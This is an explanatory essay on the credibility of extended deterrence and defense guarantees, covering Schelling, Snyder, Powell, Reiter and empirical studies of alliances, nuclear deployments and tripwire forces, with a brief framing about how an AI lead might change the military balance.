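# Stakes or military power: what makes a promise to defend an ally credible, and what an AI lead could change

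## What makes a promise to defend another country believable?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to defeat it or to make the attacker lose more than it gains. States mostly use it to protect themselves. In extended deterrence, a state tries to prevent an attack on another country by threatening to fight for that country. CFR Education's glossary entry *extended deterrence* gives two everyday names for the American version of this promise, "security guarantee" and "nuclear umbrella".

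A defense guarantee involves three parties. The patron gives the guarantee (much of the literature calls this state the defender). The protégé is the country the guarantee protects, with or without a treaty. The challenger is the state that might attack the protégé. The challenger has to guess what the patron would do in a war that has not started and that the patron would much rather avoid. A declaration does little to settle the question, because announcing a commitment does not make it true and even a true one may not be believed, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*.

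The best-known current guarantee is the American commitment to the other 31 members of NATO. Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, the members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each promises to assist with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. The United States must therefore help an attacked ally, but it can decide whether to go to war. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, the United States chose this wording so that no aggressive European action could drag it into a war. Russian planners cannot tell from the treaty alone whether American soldiers would fight for Estonia.

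In April 2026 President Donald Trump said he was "absolutely" considering taking the United States out of NATO, as James Lindsay recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). In June the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, began a six-month review of American forces in Europe and urged Europeans to take the lead in their own defence, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026). Daalder (2026) writes in *This is How NATO Dies* that the accompanying questionnaire asked each ally whether it had been "publicly supportive" of Trump's foreign policy, and included a hint that the answer would help decide which troops stayed. These statements did not change the size of the American arsenal, but they gave observers a reason to reconsider whether Washington would use it for Europe.

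A guarantee mostly works by keeping crises from starting. Most researchers now use the political scientist Patrick Morgan's distinction between general and immediate deterrence, and *Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush 2010) explains why it matters. General deterrence works before anyone has made a specific threat, as when NATO maintains forces, Russia takes account of them, and no crisis begins. A patron attempts immediate deterrence after a challenger has threatened the protégé, as the Soviet Union threatened the Western position in Berlin from 1958. If a patron needs immediate deterrence, general deterrence has already failed. Historical crises are therefore a skewed sample, because in each of them the challenger had considered the guarantee and decided to press anyway.

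### Capability, stakes, resolve and credibility

Strength, commitment, will and credibility are four separate things, and each can change without the others. People who argue about defense guarantees often use the words almost interchangeably.

Capability is the military means to defend the protégé or punish the challenger at a given level of loss to the patron. If two patrons could each sink an invasion fleet, but one would lose a few ships while the other would expose its own cities to nuclear attack, the first has far more usable capability. The balance of capability compares the opposing sides' military means.

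Stakes, or interests, are what a state would lose or gain if the protégé fell. A patron's stakes might include trade, bases, a buffer against a rival, or the confidence of its other allies. The challenger has stakes too, and the balance of interests is how the two states' stakes compare. (Randall Schweller uses the same phrase for a different idea, a theory of why states pick the alliances they do.) The balance of interests need not move with the military balance. An AI lead, meaning an advantage in AI large enough to change the military balance between a patron and its rivals, might make the patron stronger while reducing its need for its allies.

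Resolve is the cost or risk of war that a state will accept rather than give way. States tend to fight harder for what matters more to them, but Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that resolve depends on more than the stakes. In a talk summarised in SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), he divided it into features of the situation, which include the stakes, and dispositions that the actor brings along. The same argument appears in an abstract for a talk at UC Santa Barbara, which compares two wars. France stayed in the First World War after nearly a third of a million of its soldiers had been killed, wounded or lost at Verdun alone, while the United States halted its operations in Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu. Stakes explain a good part of that difference, because the German army was on French soil and no Somali militia threatened American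 territory, but they probably do not explain all of it. Two governments with the same amount to lose can differ in patience, tolerance for casualties, or how much they mind backing down.

Resolve also depends on capability, which is the other reason to distinguish it from stakes. If two patrons value a protégé equally, but one is nearly sure to save it by fighting and the other has a one in ten chance, the first will reasonably accept more casualties. It has more resolve, even though its stakes are the same, because fighting is more likely to succeed.

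Credibility is how likely the challenger thinks it is that the patron would carry out its threat. Capability, stakes and resolve belong to the patron, but credibility is the challenger's judgment, which can be wrong. The challenger may doubt a patron that fully intends to fight, or believe one that would back down. The challenger can't rely on the patron's word, because every patron has a motive to say that it would fight. As Kertzer stressed in his talk, nobody can observe resolve directly, and another side's breaking point is hard to work out.

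Scholars and analysts define credibility differently, which causes some needless disagreement. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer from Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to shed some of its commitments, calls a threat credible when the adversary perceives both the capability and the will behind it. Quackenbush defines credibility more narrowly, as the opponent's estimate of the probability that a state prefers fighting to backing down. The definition here is slightly wider than his, because a patron might end up fighting even if it preferred not to, for instance after losing control of events, and a challenger would be wise to count that possibility too.

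### Doubtful threats that deter, and believed threats that do not

A threat's credibility is different from its effectiveness, a point usually credited to Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes his rule of thumb that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Soviet Union, but 95 percent to reassure the allies.

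Some invented numbers show how 5 percent could be enough. Say that taking the protégé is worth 10 to the challenger, and that a war with the patron would leave it 1,000 worse off. If the challenger puts the chance of war at 5 percent, an attack offers an expected gain of 9.5 (95 percent of 10) against an expected loss of 50 (5 percent of 1,000). The challenger stays at home, even though it thinks the patron is almost certainly bluffing. Now suppose that war would cost it only 20. The expected loss falls to 1 and the attack looks attractive. To stop it, the patron would have to get the challenger's estimate above one in three. The more terrible the threatened harm, the less belief the threat needs. (Glenn Snyder worked with sums of this kind through the idea of critical risk, the highest chance of war that a state will run rather than concede.)

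This is why nuclear guarantees can work despite a lot of scepticism. Joseph Nye recalled in Project Syndicate that some analysts doubted the United States would risk New York for the isolated enclave of West Berlin. He judged that the threat worked anyway, partly because American troops were stationed in the city. That is debatable, since nobody knows whether Moscow would have seized West Berlin without the threat, but no attack came despite the doubts.

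The calculation depends on the chance of war being above zero, but there is a serious argument that a rational challenger should sometimes put it at zero. Classical deterrence theory, as Quackenbush describes it, assumes that nuclear war is the worst outcome for everybody. If that were so, the patron would give way whenever a challenger tested it. A challenger that knew this would attack, however many cities the patron threatened to destroy. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour, whose work Quackenbush defends, call this the paradox of mutual deterrence and drop the assumption behind it. In their theory, some states would rather fight than back down, and only those states have credible threats. Quackenbush adds that states without nuclear weapons have not been noticeably cautious towards states that have them. Healey's rule survives this objection, but it needs a reason for the challenger to put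 the chance at 5 percent rather than zero. One plausible reason is that no government can be certain that another prefers surrender to war.

A promise to defend an ally can fail to deter an attack even when the challenger believes it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Saddam Hussein expected the United States to act against him but resisted anyway. He was resisting a demand to give something up, whereas deterrence aims only to stop a state from acting. But a challenger facing a guarantee may likewise be sure that the patron will fight and still attack, because it expects to win or thinks that not attacking would be worse.

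Convincing the protégé is also different from convincing its adversary. Santoro and Glosserman quote a Japanese participant in a strategic discussion who had no doubt that Washington would retaliate for a North Korean attack, but worried that he would be dead by then. He wanted Washington to convince Pyongyang that it would retaliate.

### Two simple answers

One answer is that challengers believe a promise when the country making it is stronger than they are. A challenger can count tanks and missiles, but it can't see intentions, which can change in an afternoon. Schelling described it as a tradition of military planning to attend to an enemy's capabilities and not its intentions. The better argument for this view is that strength limits the damage a patron would suffer by keeping its word. Threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would ruin whoever made them, but a patron that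 could win quickly and with little damage to itself would go to war over even a modest interest in the protégé.

The rival answer is that challengers believe the side that cares more. When each side can do the other appalling damage, neither can win without unacceptable losses, so extra military strength makes little difference and the outcome depends on who gives way first. That ought to be the side with less to lose by giving way. Kenkel and Schram (2024) modelled crises that can escalate by accident and found broad support for this in what they call contests of nerves, where more resolved actors run greater risks of escalation and get better outcomes. But where resolve also affects how hard a state competes at lower levels of conflict, they found that the more resolved side may choose less risky measures. If the side that cares more is more believable, a country defending a distant ally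 may be at a disadvantage. Santoro and Glosserman cite a Chinese strategist who sees territory in East Asia as China's vital interest, while the United States is mainly protecting the credibility of its own promises. If he is right, sending more American ships will not make up for the difference in stakes.

Explaining credibility by military power alone or by stakes alone has problems. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American forces would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the same forces would defend France. Military power can't explain that difference, because it was the same in both cases.

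The guarantee that Britain and France gave Poland in 1939 counts against the second. The threat was sincere, since both countries declared war when Germany invaded, but it did not prevent the invasion. The political scientist Daryl Press argues in *The Credibility of Power* (2004) that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. The example is not conclusive, because Hitler may also have thought that he wanted Poland more than Britain wanted to save it.

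The three theorists who matter most for this question each emphasized different sources of credibility. Schelling argued that a patron makes its promise believable by giving up its own ways of backing out and by accepting some risk of a war that nobody wants. Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tied a state's resolve to the value of what is at stake for it. Press concluded in his doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), that a threat is credible only when it serves substantial interests and the state making it has enough power to carry it out. Because Press made power a separate condition, the common summary that all three theorists ranked stakes above power is wrong about him.

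## Why did Schelling think military power was not enough to protect an ally?

Schelling came to deterrence from the economics of bargaining. A buyer who announces a final offer has a reason to lie about whether it is final, and the seller knows this. The introduction to Dan Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) describes how Schelling applied this problem to foreign policy in the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration was threatening to answer even minor attacks on its allies with general nuclear war. If the Soviet Union could strike back, an American president would have to choose between national suicide and abandoning the ally. Soviet leaders could guess that he would prefer to abandon the ally, and more American bombs would not change that guess.

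*The Art of Commitment* opens by comparing California with France, and the difference is that the United States would have to decide whether to defend France. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first calculated whether that was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a policy choice, and another cabinet might have rejected it. Schelling drew the line, very roughly, at the national border. Everyone takes for granted that a state will defend what lies inside its border, but a government that promises to defend anything outside has to overcome the suspicion that it will reconsider.

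Schelling also asked why California itself is safe. He reasoned that if Washington let the Soviets have it, Washington could not persuade them that it would fight for Oregon or Texas. To protect an ally, a country has to put it in a somewhat similar position, so that losing the ally would make the country's other promises hard to believe too.

Schelling's reading of Hungary supports the idea that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would ruin the state that made it, as long as the other side believes it. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the West stayed out. Schelling thought Western governments held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. He did not think they believed themselves weaker or expected to suffer more in a war. But Hungary is weak evidence that a state can make its threats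 believable through skill. Western stakes there were small, and Schelling himself thought any American commitment to the country did not amount to much, so someone who looked only at stakes would have predicted the same outcome.

Schelling thought that the West had also helped make the Soviet Union's commitment to its satellites credible. Western politicians talked about every satellite as if it were Russian soil. If they showed that they expected Soviet leaders to treat an intrusion into Hungary like an intrusion into Moscow, those leaders could hardly react more mildly without losing face. Meanwhile, the same politicians openly doubted whether the United States would fight for Western Europe.

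### How a patron gives up its own choices

Schelling's advice to a patron starts with who has to move next. An enemy will keep advancing on an army with an intact bridge behind it, because the army may retreat. If the army burns the bridge, it can only fight, and the enemy must decide whether to start a battle that neither side wants. Schelling said the enemy then has the "last clear chance" to avoid the battle, a term he borrowed from accident law. He also repeated a story in which Khrushchev supposedly remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When somebody pointed out that it was not worth a war to him either, Khrushchev agreed, but said that the West would be the side that had to cross a frontier.

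A patron can make a rival's intervention riskier by sending in its own troops first. In 1958 the United States landed ten or twelve thousand troops in Lebanon during a crisis, before the Soviet Union had made any move in the region. Schelling doubted that the landing was a neat operation, but he thought it made the next step harder for Moscow, because any significant Soviet intervention in Lebanon, Jordan or even Iraq would now have carried a much higher chance of a direct clash with Americans.

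This is also why he thought it easier to deter an adversary than to "compel" it, his word for making it do something, such as withdraw. A state that deters can lay a minefield, for example, and wait indefinitely, while a state that compels has to act first, set a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the adversary gives in. Giving in is then more humiliating because the retreat is public. The Soviet Union could say it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but it could not say it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

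The patron also has to give up its own ways out of the promise. In the early 1960s the US Defense Department had more or less adopted the principle that the country should have plenty of options in a crisis. Schelling agreed, but he also defended the contrary principle that certain options are "an embarrassment". If a president could abandon an ally without much disgrace, a challenger would expect him to do so. Schelling even claimed that deterrence usually fails because somebody thought he saw an option that Washington had failed to dispose of. Giving up such options changes both what the patron appears to want and what it will want to do when the attack comes.

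A Norwegian directive of 1949, which Schelling mentions in a footnote, took this idea to an extreme. It required officers to mobilise if Norway was attacked, whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop issued in the government's name as false. Norway's threat was already easy to believe because it was defending its own territory, whereas a patron has to find a way to make its threat to defend another country's territory comparably believable.

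West Berlin was Schelling's main example. About 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 with their allies, could not have held the city against the Red Army, but he wrote that they could die in a manner that guaranteed the fighting could not stop there. The western sectors were small, clearly marked and occupied by Western troops, so Washington could not have disputed that an attack had happened. The commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligations as not requiring them to knock it down, and they did. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this.

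Vague boundaries also invite what Schelling called salami tactics, in which a challenger advances in steps too small to set off the promised response. He compared this to a child who has been told not to go in the water and starts by dangling his feet in it.

Cutting off one's own retreat can make a promise credible, but Schelling saw that an ally could also use this tactic to bind its protector. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese mainland, from which they could hardly escape under fire. This committed him to defend the island and, in practice, committed Washington to rescue him.

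### Linked promises and shared danger

Most places that the United States had promised to defend were not worth a nuclear war in themselves. Schelling argued that Washington was committed to them mainly because its threats depended on one another. If it gave way in Berlin, Soviet leaders would not believe it elsewhere. For him the reputation that mattered most was with those leaders, and what Europeans or Asians thought of American courage came second. The Formosa resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress backed the defense of Taiwan, was in his view chiefly a public ceremony for the benefit of Moscow and Beijing. Congress was making the obligation larger by announcing it. (All this assumes that challengers judge a state by its past conduct, which Press disputes.)

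The United States could take on only a limited number of such obligations. Schelling warned that if Congress passed a similar resolution for every small territory, it would "cheapen the currency". He also doubted that the United States could ever identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed. But a country could also be committed without a treaty. After China attacked India in 1962, he concluded that the United States might be nearly as bound to prevent the conquest of India as if it had signed one, because it could not let the Soviet Union or China learn that large conquests were safe.

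A patron that could not abandon its ally without disgrace might prefer disgrace to annihilation. Schelling answered that the patron need only threaten to begin a process that might end in annihilation. Nobody had specified what the West would do if the Soviets attacked Berlin. It would presumably resist, then try to push the attackers back, then perhaps try to reconquer the city. At some point, both sides might lose control of events. A president who would never order a nuclear war could still credibly order the first of these steps.

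Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) describes how such a crisis works. Each side has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Neither can credibly threaten to use them deliberately, but each can raise the chance of a catastrophe by, for example, fighting a limited war. At every stage, a government either backs down or holds out a little longer at a somewhat higher risk. The crisis ends when one side finds the danger too great and backs down, or when the catastrophe happens.

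Powell measures a state's resolve as the highest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept to prevail. A state would accept more risk the more it values winning and the more it would lose by giving in, but less risk the worse the possible disaster.

Suppose a patron would accept a 10 percent risk of nuclear war to keep its ally, and a challenger would accept 4 percent to take it. If both know this, the challenger won't start a crisis, because it would eventually have to back down. They don't need to know the exact figures, only which of them would accept more risk. The danger comes from uncertainty about whose limit is higher. A challenger that thinks the patron's limit is 2 percent may start a crisis, expecting to win quickly. By the time it discovers its mistake, the two may already have run a 3 or 4 percent risk.

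So the government that looks bolder is not necessarily more reckless. Powell complains that some historians treat leaders' fear of war as evidence against this account, even though, in the theory, leaders are afraid and carry on only because giving in looks worse. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that during the Cuban missile crisis, senior officials thought nuclear war could begin without anyone deliberately starting it, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

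Military strength still matters in Powell's model. A missile defense would make American cities less likely to be destroyed if a crisis got out of control, so the United States would accept more risk and a weaker opponent would be more likely to back down. Powell expected this effect to be modest unless the defense was very good. Unless the defense was extremely effective, he also expected it to increase the chance of a nuclear strike on the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder.

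Reiter thinks that the mechanism is mostly imaginary. He argues that accidental escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945 and that governments do not deliberately create a risk of it. In two data sets covering attempts at coercion that involved nuclear-armed states, he found no clear case in which a government won by creating such a risk, and only a partial exception in Cuba. The lack of accidental wars is weak evidence, since a few dozen crises could easily pass safely even if each carried a 1 percent risk. The lack of successful coercion is a stronger objection, because Schelling's theory requires leaders to give way for fear of losing control, and if Reiter has read the cases correctly, they have hardly ever done so.

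### Can a patron create stakes that it does not have?

Several writers of the period thought Schelling had overemphasized technique. Stephen Maxwell, in *Rationality in Deterrence* (1968), and Robert Osgood and Robert Tucker, in *Force, Order, and Justice* (1967), put more weight on each side's actual interests in a dispute. Alexander George and Richard Smoke reached a similar view from historical cases in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974). They thought strategists had focused on how to signal a commitment and neglected whether the country's interests justified it. Robert Jervis, reviewing the field in 1979, distinguished a state's intrinsic interest in a place from the additional interest it acquires by promising to defend it, and thought theorists had focused too much on the promise.

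These critics argue, roughly, that a challenger usually has a fair idea of what a territory is worth to a distant patron. It also knows that the patron's signals are meant to impress it, so it discounts them. When tested, a patron with little at stake will look for an excuse to back out, and governments are good at finding excuses. The challenger can also make it hard for itself to retreat. If both sides do this equally, the tactics cancel out, and the side that cares more about the territory should hold out longer. Powell's definition of resolve supports much of this argument, because what a state would gain by winning and lose by giving in helps determine how much risk it will run.

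Schelling had already conceded some of this. He wrote that many territories are not worth a war, and in his remark about Pakistan he admitted that treaties cannot make every ally matter equally. His best reply is that a patron's stakes can change during the bargaining. Quemoy had almost no value in itself, but the American promise gave the United States a real stake in it. Schelling thought nearly everyone in America, including the president, would have been relieved in the late 1950s if the island had sunk into the sea. Yet Secretary of State John Foster Dulles held that the United States could not abandon it under pressure, because its relations with Communist China had become tied to the island.

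Schelling could also say that intrinsic interests leave many disputes undecided. If Berlin is not worth a war to either side, we may learn more by asking which side has to fire first than by comparing how much each wants the city.

This reply seems right, since prestige and the trust of other allies are things a state can lose and so count among its stakes. But the commitment to Quemoy was an accident that Washington regretted. To show that commitment can substitute for interests, Schelling would need patrons that willingly bind themselves to places they care little about. Reiter argues that patrons rarely do this, because governments greatly fear being dragged into the wrong war and leave themselves ways out even when this makes their promises less believable. He found flexible wording in every alliance treaty signed since 1945.

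Reiter's most telling case is the Manila Pact of 1954, an American-led alliance for Southeast Asia. A later chapter of *Untied Hands* shows that Eisenhower, Kennedy, Nixon and Ford all used the pact's loose wording to keep out of conflicts involving Laos, Pakistan or South Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson used it to stay out of the 1965 war between India and Pakistan. He knew the same wording gave him a way out of Vietnam, but he felt unable to take it. Johnson therefore seems to have felt more bound by the commitment than its text required, much as Schelling would have expected. But Reiter treats Vietnam as an exception, and a patron that has signed a flexible treaty can usually find a reason not to fight.

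### Tests with treaties, warheads and troops

Political scientists now usually sort signals using James Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs. A state ties its hands by making a commitment that would hurt it to break, and sinks costs by spending resources upfront to show that it is serious. A public alliance ties hands, while stationing nuclear weapons abroad sinks costs and may tie hands too.

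In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser (2014) compared promising to defend an ally with stationing nuclear weapons on its soil. Using declassified documents and other sources, they identified 23 publicly known foreign deployments of nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. The difference in attacks between host countries and other states was statistically negligible. Countries with a nuclear-armed ally did suffer fewer attacks, and such alliances deterred much better than ordinary ones. Fuhrmann and Sechser concluded that a promise of defense can protect an ally as well as a deployment can.

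The finding partly supports Schelling's argument, because a public promise is a very easy way to create an obligation. It also partly counts against his argument, because warheads on an ally's soil look like an excellent way to keep the defender from backing out. I would be cautious about both readings.

A nuclear power may send its weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the weapons look less useful than they are. It also probably chooses allies that it would have had some reason to defend without a treaty.

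Troops stationed with an ally are a harder test of Schelling's argument, because the tripwire is his best-known idea. A tripwire force is too small to stop or seriously slow an attack, but it is supposed to deter one because the deaths of its soldiers would bring the rest of the patron's army into the war. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021) argue that such forces add little to deterrence, because a government can choose not to retaliate when its soldiers are killed. After American troops died in Beirut in 1983, the United States eventually withdrew without a public backlash, as it later did from Mogadishu. When attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men in October 1941, Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

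Survey experiments give the tripwire idea a little more support. Reiter and Poast report that Michael Tomz gave Americans a story in which a president threatened to push back an invader and then did nothing. People disapproved more if the story said that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain, using a story in which four pilots died. But both experiments also included a broken threat. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the deaths of troops stationed abroad more directly, and found that they had a small effect on support for war in some scenarios and none in others. By contrast, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, predicts that nationalism will force a patron to honour its commitment once a small force is in place.

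Reiter and Poast's other objection applies even if the patron would certainly want revenge. A challenger may hope to win before help arrives and then fortify its position, leaving the patron with a much harder war than the one it promised to fight. They cite a 2016 RAND war game in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. NATO would then have had to decide whether to begin a large war to recover the Baltic states.

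Korea is their best evidence. When the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim estimated up to 20,000, and a South Korean army of 60,000. Stalin refused, citing the American troops as one of his main reasons. By September, the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 American troops were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over in days. Stalin said that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

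Stalin's haste suggests that he thought the Americans might well fight and wanted the invasion to succeed before they could intervene. He would have had less reason to hurry if he had been sure that the United States did not care about Korea. Reiter and Poast argue against the popular explanation that the invasion happened because Secretary of State Dean Acheson had left South Korea outside the American defense perimeter in a speech that January. They point out that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. The withdrawal, however, made South Korea easier to conquer and may have led Stalin to think that Washington valued the country less. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was necessary or sufficient to cause the war.

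Their case from 1914 is more speculative. Britain had no troops in Belgium, and they argue that a substantial force there would have deterred Germany. In 1912 Alfred von Schlieffen, the former German chief of staff, wrote that marching through Belgium would be very difficult if the English army was present. But Germany never faced such a force, so we can't know whether it would have been deterred.

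The archives also raise doubts about Berlin. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later planned to invade the western sectors, and that Soviet and East German officials did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. They conclude that the garrison had no planned attack to deter. This conclusion goes too far because, as *The Art of Commitment* points out, an adversary may never consider attacking where general deterrence works, and then there would be no decision to find in the archives. But the documents do mean that Schelling cannot use Berlin as proof.

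### What a deployment tells a challenger

*Being There*, a 2017 draft paper by Erik Gartzke and Koji Kagotani, offers another explanation of why troops might deter. A patron with many allies and a limited budget cannot station soldiers everywhere, so where it puts them shows which allies it values most. On this view, soldiers deter mainly because they are expensive, and much less because they could force the patron into a war.

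They tested the idea on 45 American allies between 1950 and 2001, using 1,130 yearly observations. For each year, they calculated the share of an ally's rivals that started a militarised dispute with it, which averaged 17 percent. They also measured how fast American spending on troops in the ally's territory was growing compared with overall spending. They made a similar measure for troops stationed nearby but outside the ally, giving more weight to closer forces.

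Relatively faster troop growth in an ally's own country went with fewer challenges, while faster growth nearby went with more. A rise of 100 percentage points in the measure for troops in the country reduced the odds of a challenge by about 9 percent. The same rise for troops nearby roughly tripled the odds, but a change that large would be extreme. A more typical change of 17 points raises the odds by about a fifth.

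The result for nearby forces fits Schelling's remark about embarrassing options well. Troops who can go anywhere give the patron more choices, so a challenger may doubt that the patron will send them. The result for troops on an ally's soil is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when Gartzke and Kagotani allowed for lasting differences between allies, although the result for nearby forces held. They preferred the version without that adjustment, partly because few of the individual country differences were significant. That is a weak reason, since lasting differences between, for example, West Germany and a quiet ally in Latin America could bias a study like this.

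Military moves during a crisis are also hard to interpret. Branislav Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) models mobilising troops as a step that both shows resolve and improves a state's chances if war comes. A government that began by bluffing may therefore end up moving enough forces to make fighting worthwhile. In the model, a bluff can succeed, and a peaceful outcome may involve more military effort than a war.

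Abigail Post and Todd Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* (2024), tried to separate these effects with new data on threats made in international crises. They found that mobilising forces made compellent threats more successful, probably by changing the local balance of military power. There was little sign that the political damage from backing down explained the effect. This result does not apply directly to defense guarantees, because Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, and a state trying to force an opponent out may need usable strength more than a patron that only has to wait. But it agrees with what Reiter and Poast found in Korea, where Stalin seems to have paid more attention to what American troops could do than to what their presence meant.

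On this evidence, signals can reveal a patron's stakes or add to them, but they do not replace them. A patron reveals its stakes when it spends scarce money on one ally and not another. The American promise at Quemoy added to American stakes there, an effect that Schelling saw and his critics tended to miss. But researchers can observe only the signals that patrons chose to send, and patrons mostly send them on behalf of countries they already value. A clean test would require a patron to give some of its least important allies the treaties and garrisons it normally keeps for the most important ones, which no government has a reason to do.

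## How did Snyder connect an ally's value to the risks its patron will run?

Schelling's critics thought that a patron's interests matter more than its skill at making it hard to back down, but they mostly didn't say how strong those interests must be. That depends on how bad the war would be, since a patron can give up an ally it values highly to avoid a terrible war, yet defend one it hardly cares about if the war would be easy. Glenn Snyder, a political scientist who taught at the University of North Carolina, studied this trade-off on and off for almost forty years.

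### Stopping an attack and avenging it

In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder began by distinguishing deterrence, which means preventing an attack, from defense, which means reducing the losses if an attack comes anyway. A country can be good at one and bad at the other. It might have missiles that could wreck an invader's cities but no army to stop him at the border, or it might have the army but no missiles.

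Snyder proposed that a government choose its forces by adding the money they cost to the expected loss from an attack, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. As an invented example, suppose an ally faces a 4 percent chance of an attack that would do 500 units of damage, so its expected loss is 20. For the same money, it can buy tanks that would cut the damage to 300, or nuclear weapons that would cut the chance of an attack to 2 percent but raise the damage to 700. The tanks reduce the expected loss to 12 and the nuclear weapons reduce it only to 14. But if the nuclear weapons cut the chance of an attack to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 7 and they are the better purchase. Nobody knew numbers like these, though much of NATO's Cold War argument about strategy depended on them.

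Snyder also distinguished two kinds of deterrence, in a short 1959 study and again in the book. Deterrence by denial persuades the challenger that it probably won't get the territory, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that it will suffer more than the territory is worth even if it gets it. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, a challenger will usually think denial very likely, since troops under attack tend to shoot back, but the damage it expects is limited and fairly easy to estimate. Punishment would do far more damage, but the challenger has reason to doubt that it would happen, because a patron facing nuclear retaliation may hesitate.

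Two superpowers that could destroy each other might each feel freer to start a smaller conflict, which is a problem for a patron with a distant ally. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox and usually credit it to Snyder. A stable nuclear balance might make an invasion of West Germany more likely, because Soviet missiles would "deter our deterrent", a phrase Robert Jervis adapted from Paul Nitze.

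Troops stationed on the ally's border can stop an attack, but they also affect whether the challenger expects punishment to follow. According to Yamashita, Snyder thought they could make punishment more believable in several ways. American soldiers could act as a tripwire. A force strong enough to prevent a quick seizure also helped, because a threat of nuclear war is not much use for ejecting an army that has already dug in. (Slack's dissertation on conventional tripwires adds that the patron must be able to send reinforcements once the fighting starts.) Short-range nuclear weapons could help too, as long as they looked like a step towards using larger ones.

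But Snyder also thought a patron could station too large a force on the border. NATO's conventional forces would make the American nuclear threat more believable up to about forty divisions, but less believable beyond that, since Soviet planners would conclude that Washington was getting ready to fight without nuclear weapons. A long conventional war would also weaken the threat, because it would give American leaders time to think about what they had promised. Short-range nuclear weapons would weaken it too if NATO tied them to a plan for keeping the war limited.

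European governments worried about this when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced in 1962 that NATO should meet a conventional attack with conventional forces and escalate only if it had to. Washington wanted to avoid being rushed into an all-out nuclear war. West Germany, which any war would have devastated, did not want the Soviets to have time to calculate their risks. NATO did not adopt the strategy until December 1967. In the meantime, it moved its line of defense forward to the East German and Czechoslovak borders. This made little military sense because there was nothing behind the line if it broke, but it put allied troops in the way of any attack from the first hour.

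Snyder's reasoning is coherent, but his figure of forty divisions was an estimate of how Soviet planners would interpret an army, and nobody could check it. Even if he was right about the nuclear threat, a larger army would also have made an invasion more likely to fail. West Germany might have been safer with fifty divisions and a less believable nuclear threat than with thirty divisions and a more believable one. His own method of adding up expected losses requires comparing the two.

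### What a patron loses with an ally

Whether a patron would take these risks depends on what it would lose if it lost the ally. Later writers usually credit Snyder with distinguishing three kinds of value a territory can have: intrinsic, strategic and deterrent. Intrinsic value is what the patron would care about even if it had no rivals, such as trade, family ties, or a liking for the people who live there. Strategic value is what the territory adds to the military strength of whoever holds it. Deterrent value is how much defending the territory makes the patron's other promises more credible.

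Allies combine these three kinds of value in very different proportions. Iceland has few people and no army, but it lies on the sea route between Greenland and Britain, so its value to the United States is mostly strategic. Quemoy's value was almost entirely deterrent. West Germany had a lot of all three kinds.

The mixture matters because different events destroy different kinds of value. A bomber base loses much of its strategic value once the patron has missiles that can reach the same targets from home, but the patron's trade with the country is unaffected. If the patron fights for an ally and is defeated, it loses its trade and bases there, just as it would have by standing aside. But it probably keeps a good part of the deterrent value, because it has shown that it fights for its allies. Deterrent value is therefore mainly a reason to fight, and only to a lesser degree a reason to win.

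### How much risk is an ally worth?

The idea of putting a number on the risk a state would accept came from early work on threats. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategy analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, modeled threats as a two-player game in a March 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the threat is inherently implausible. Ellsberg suggested four ways to make it more believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

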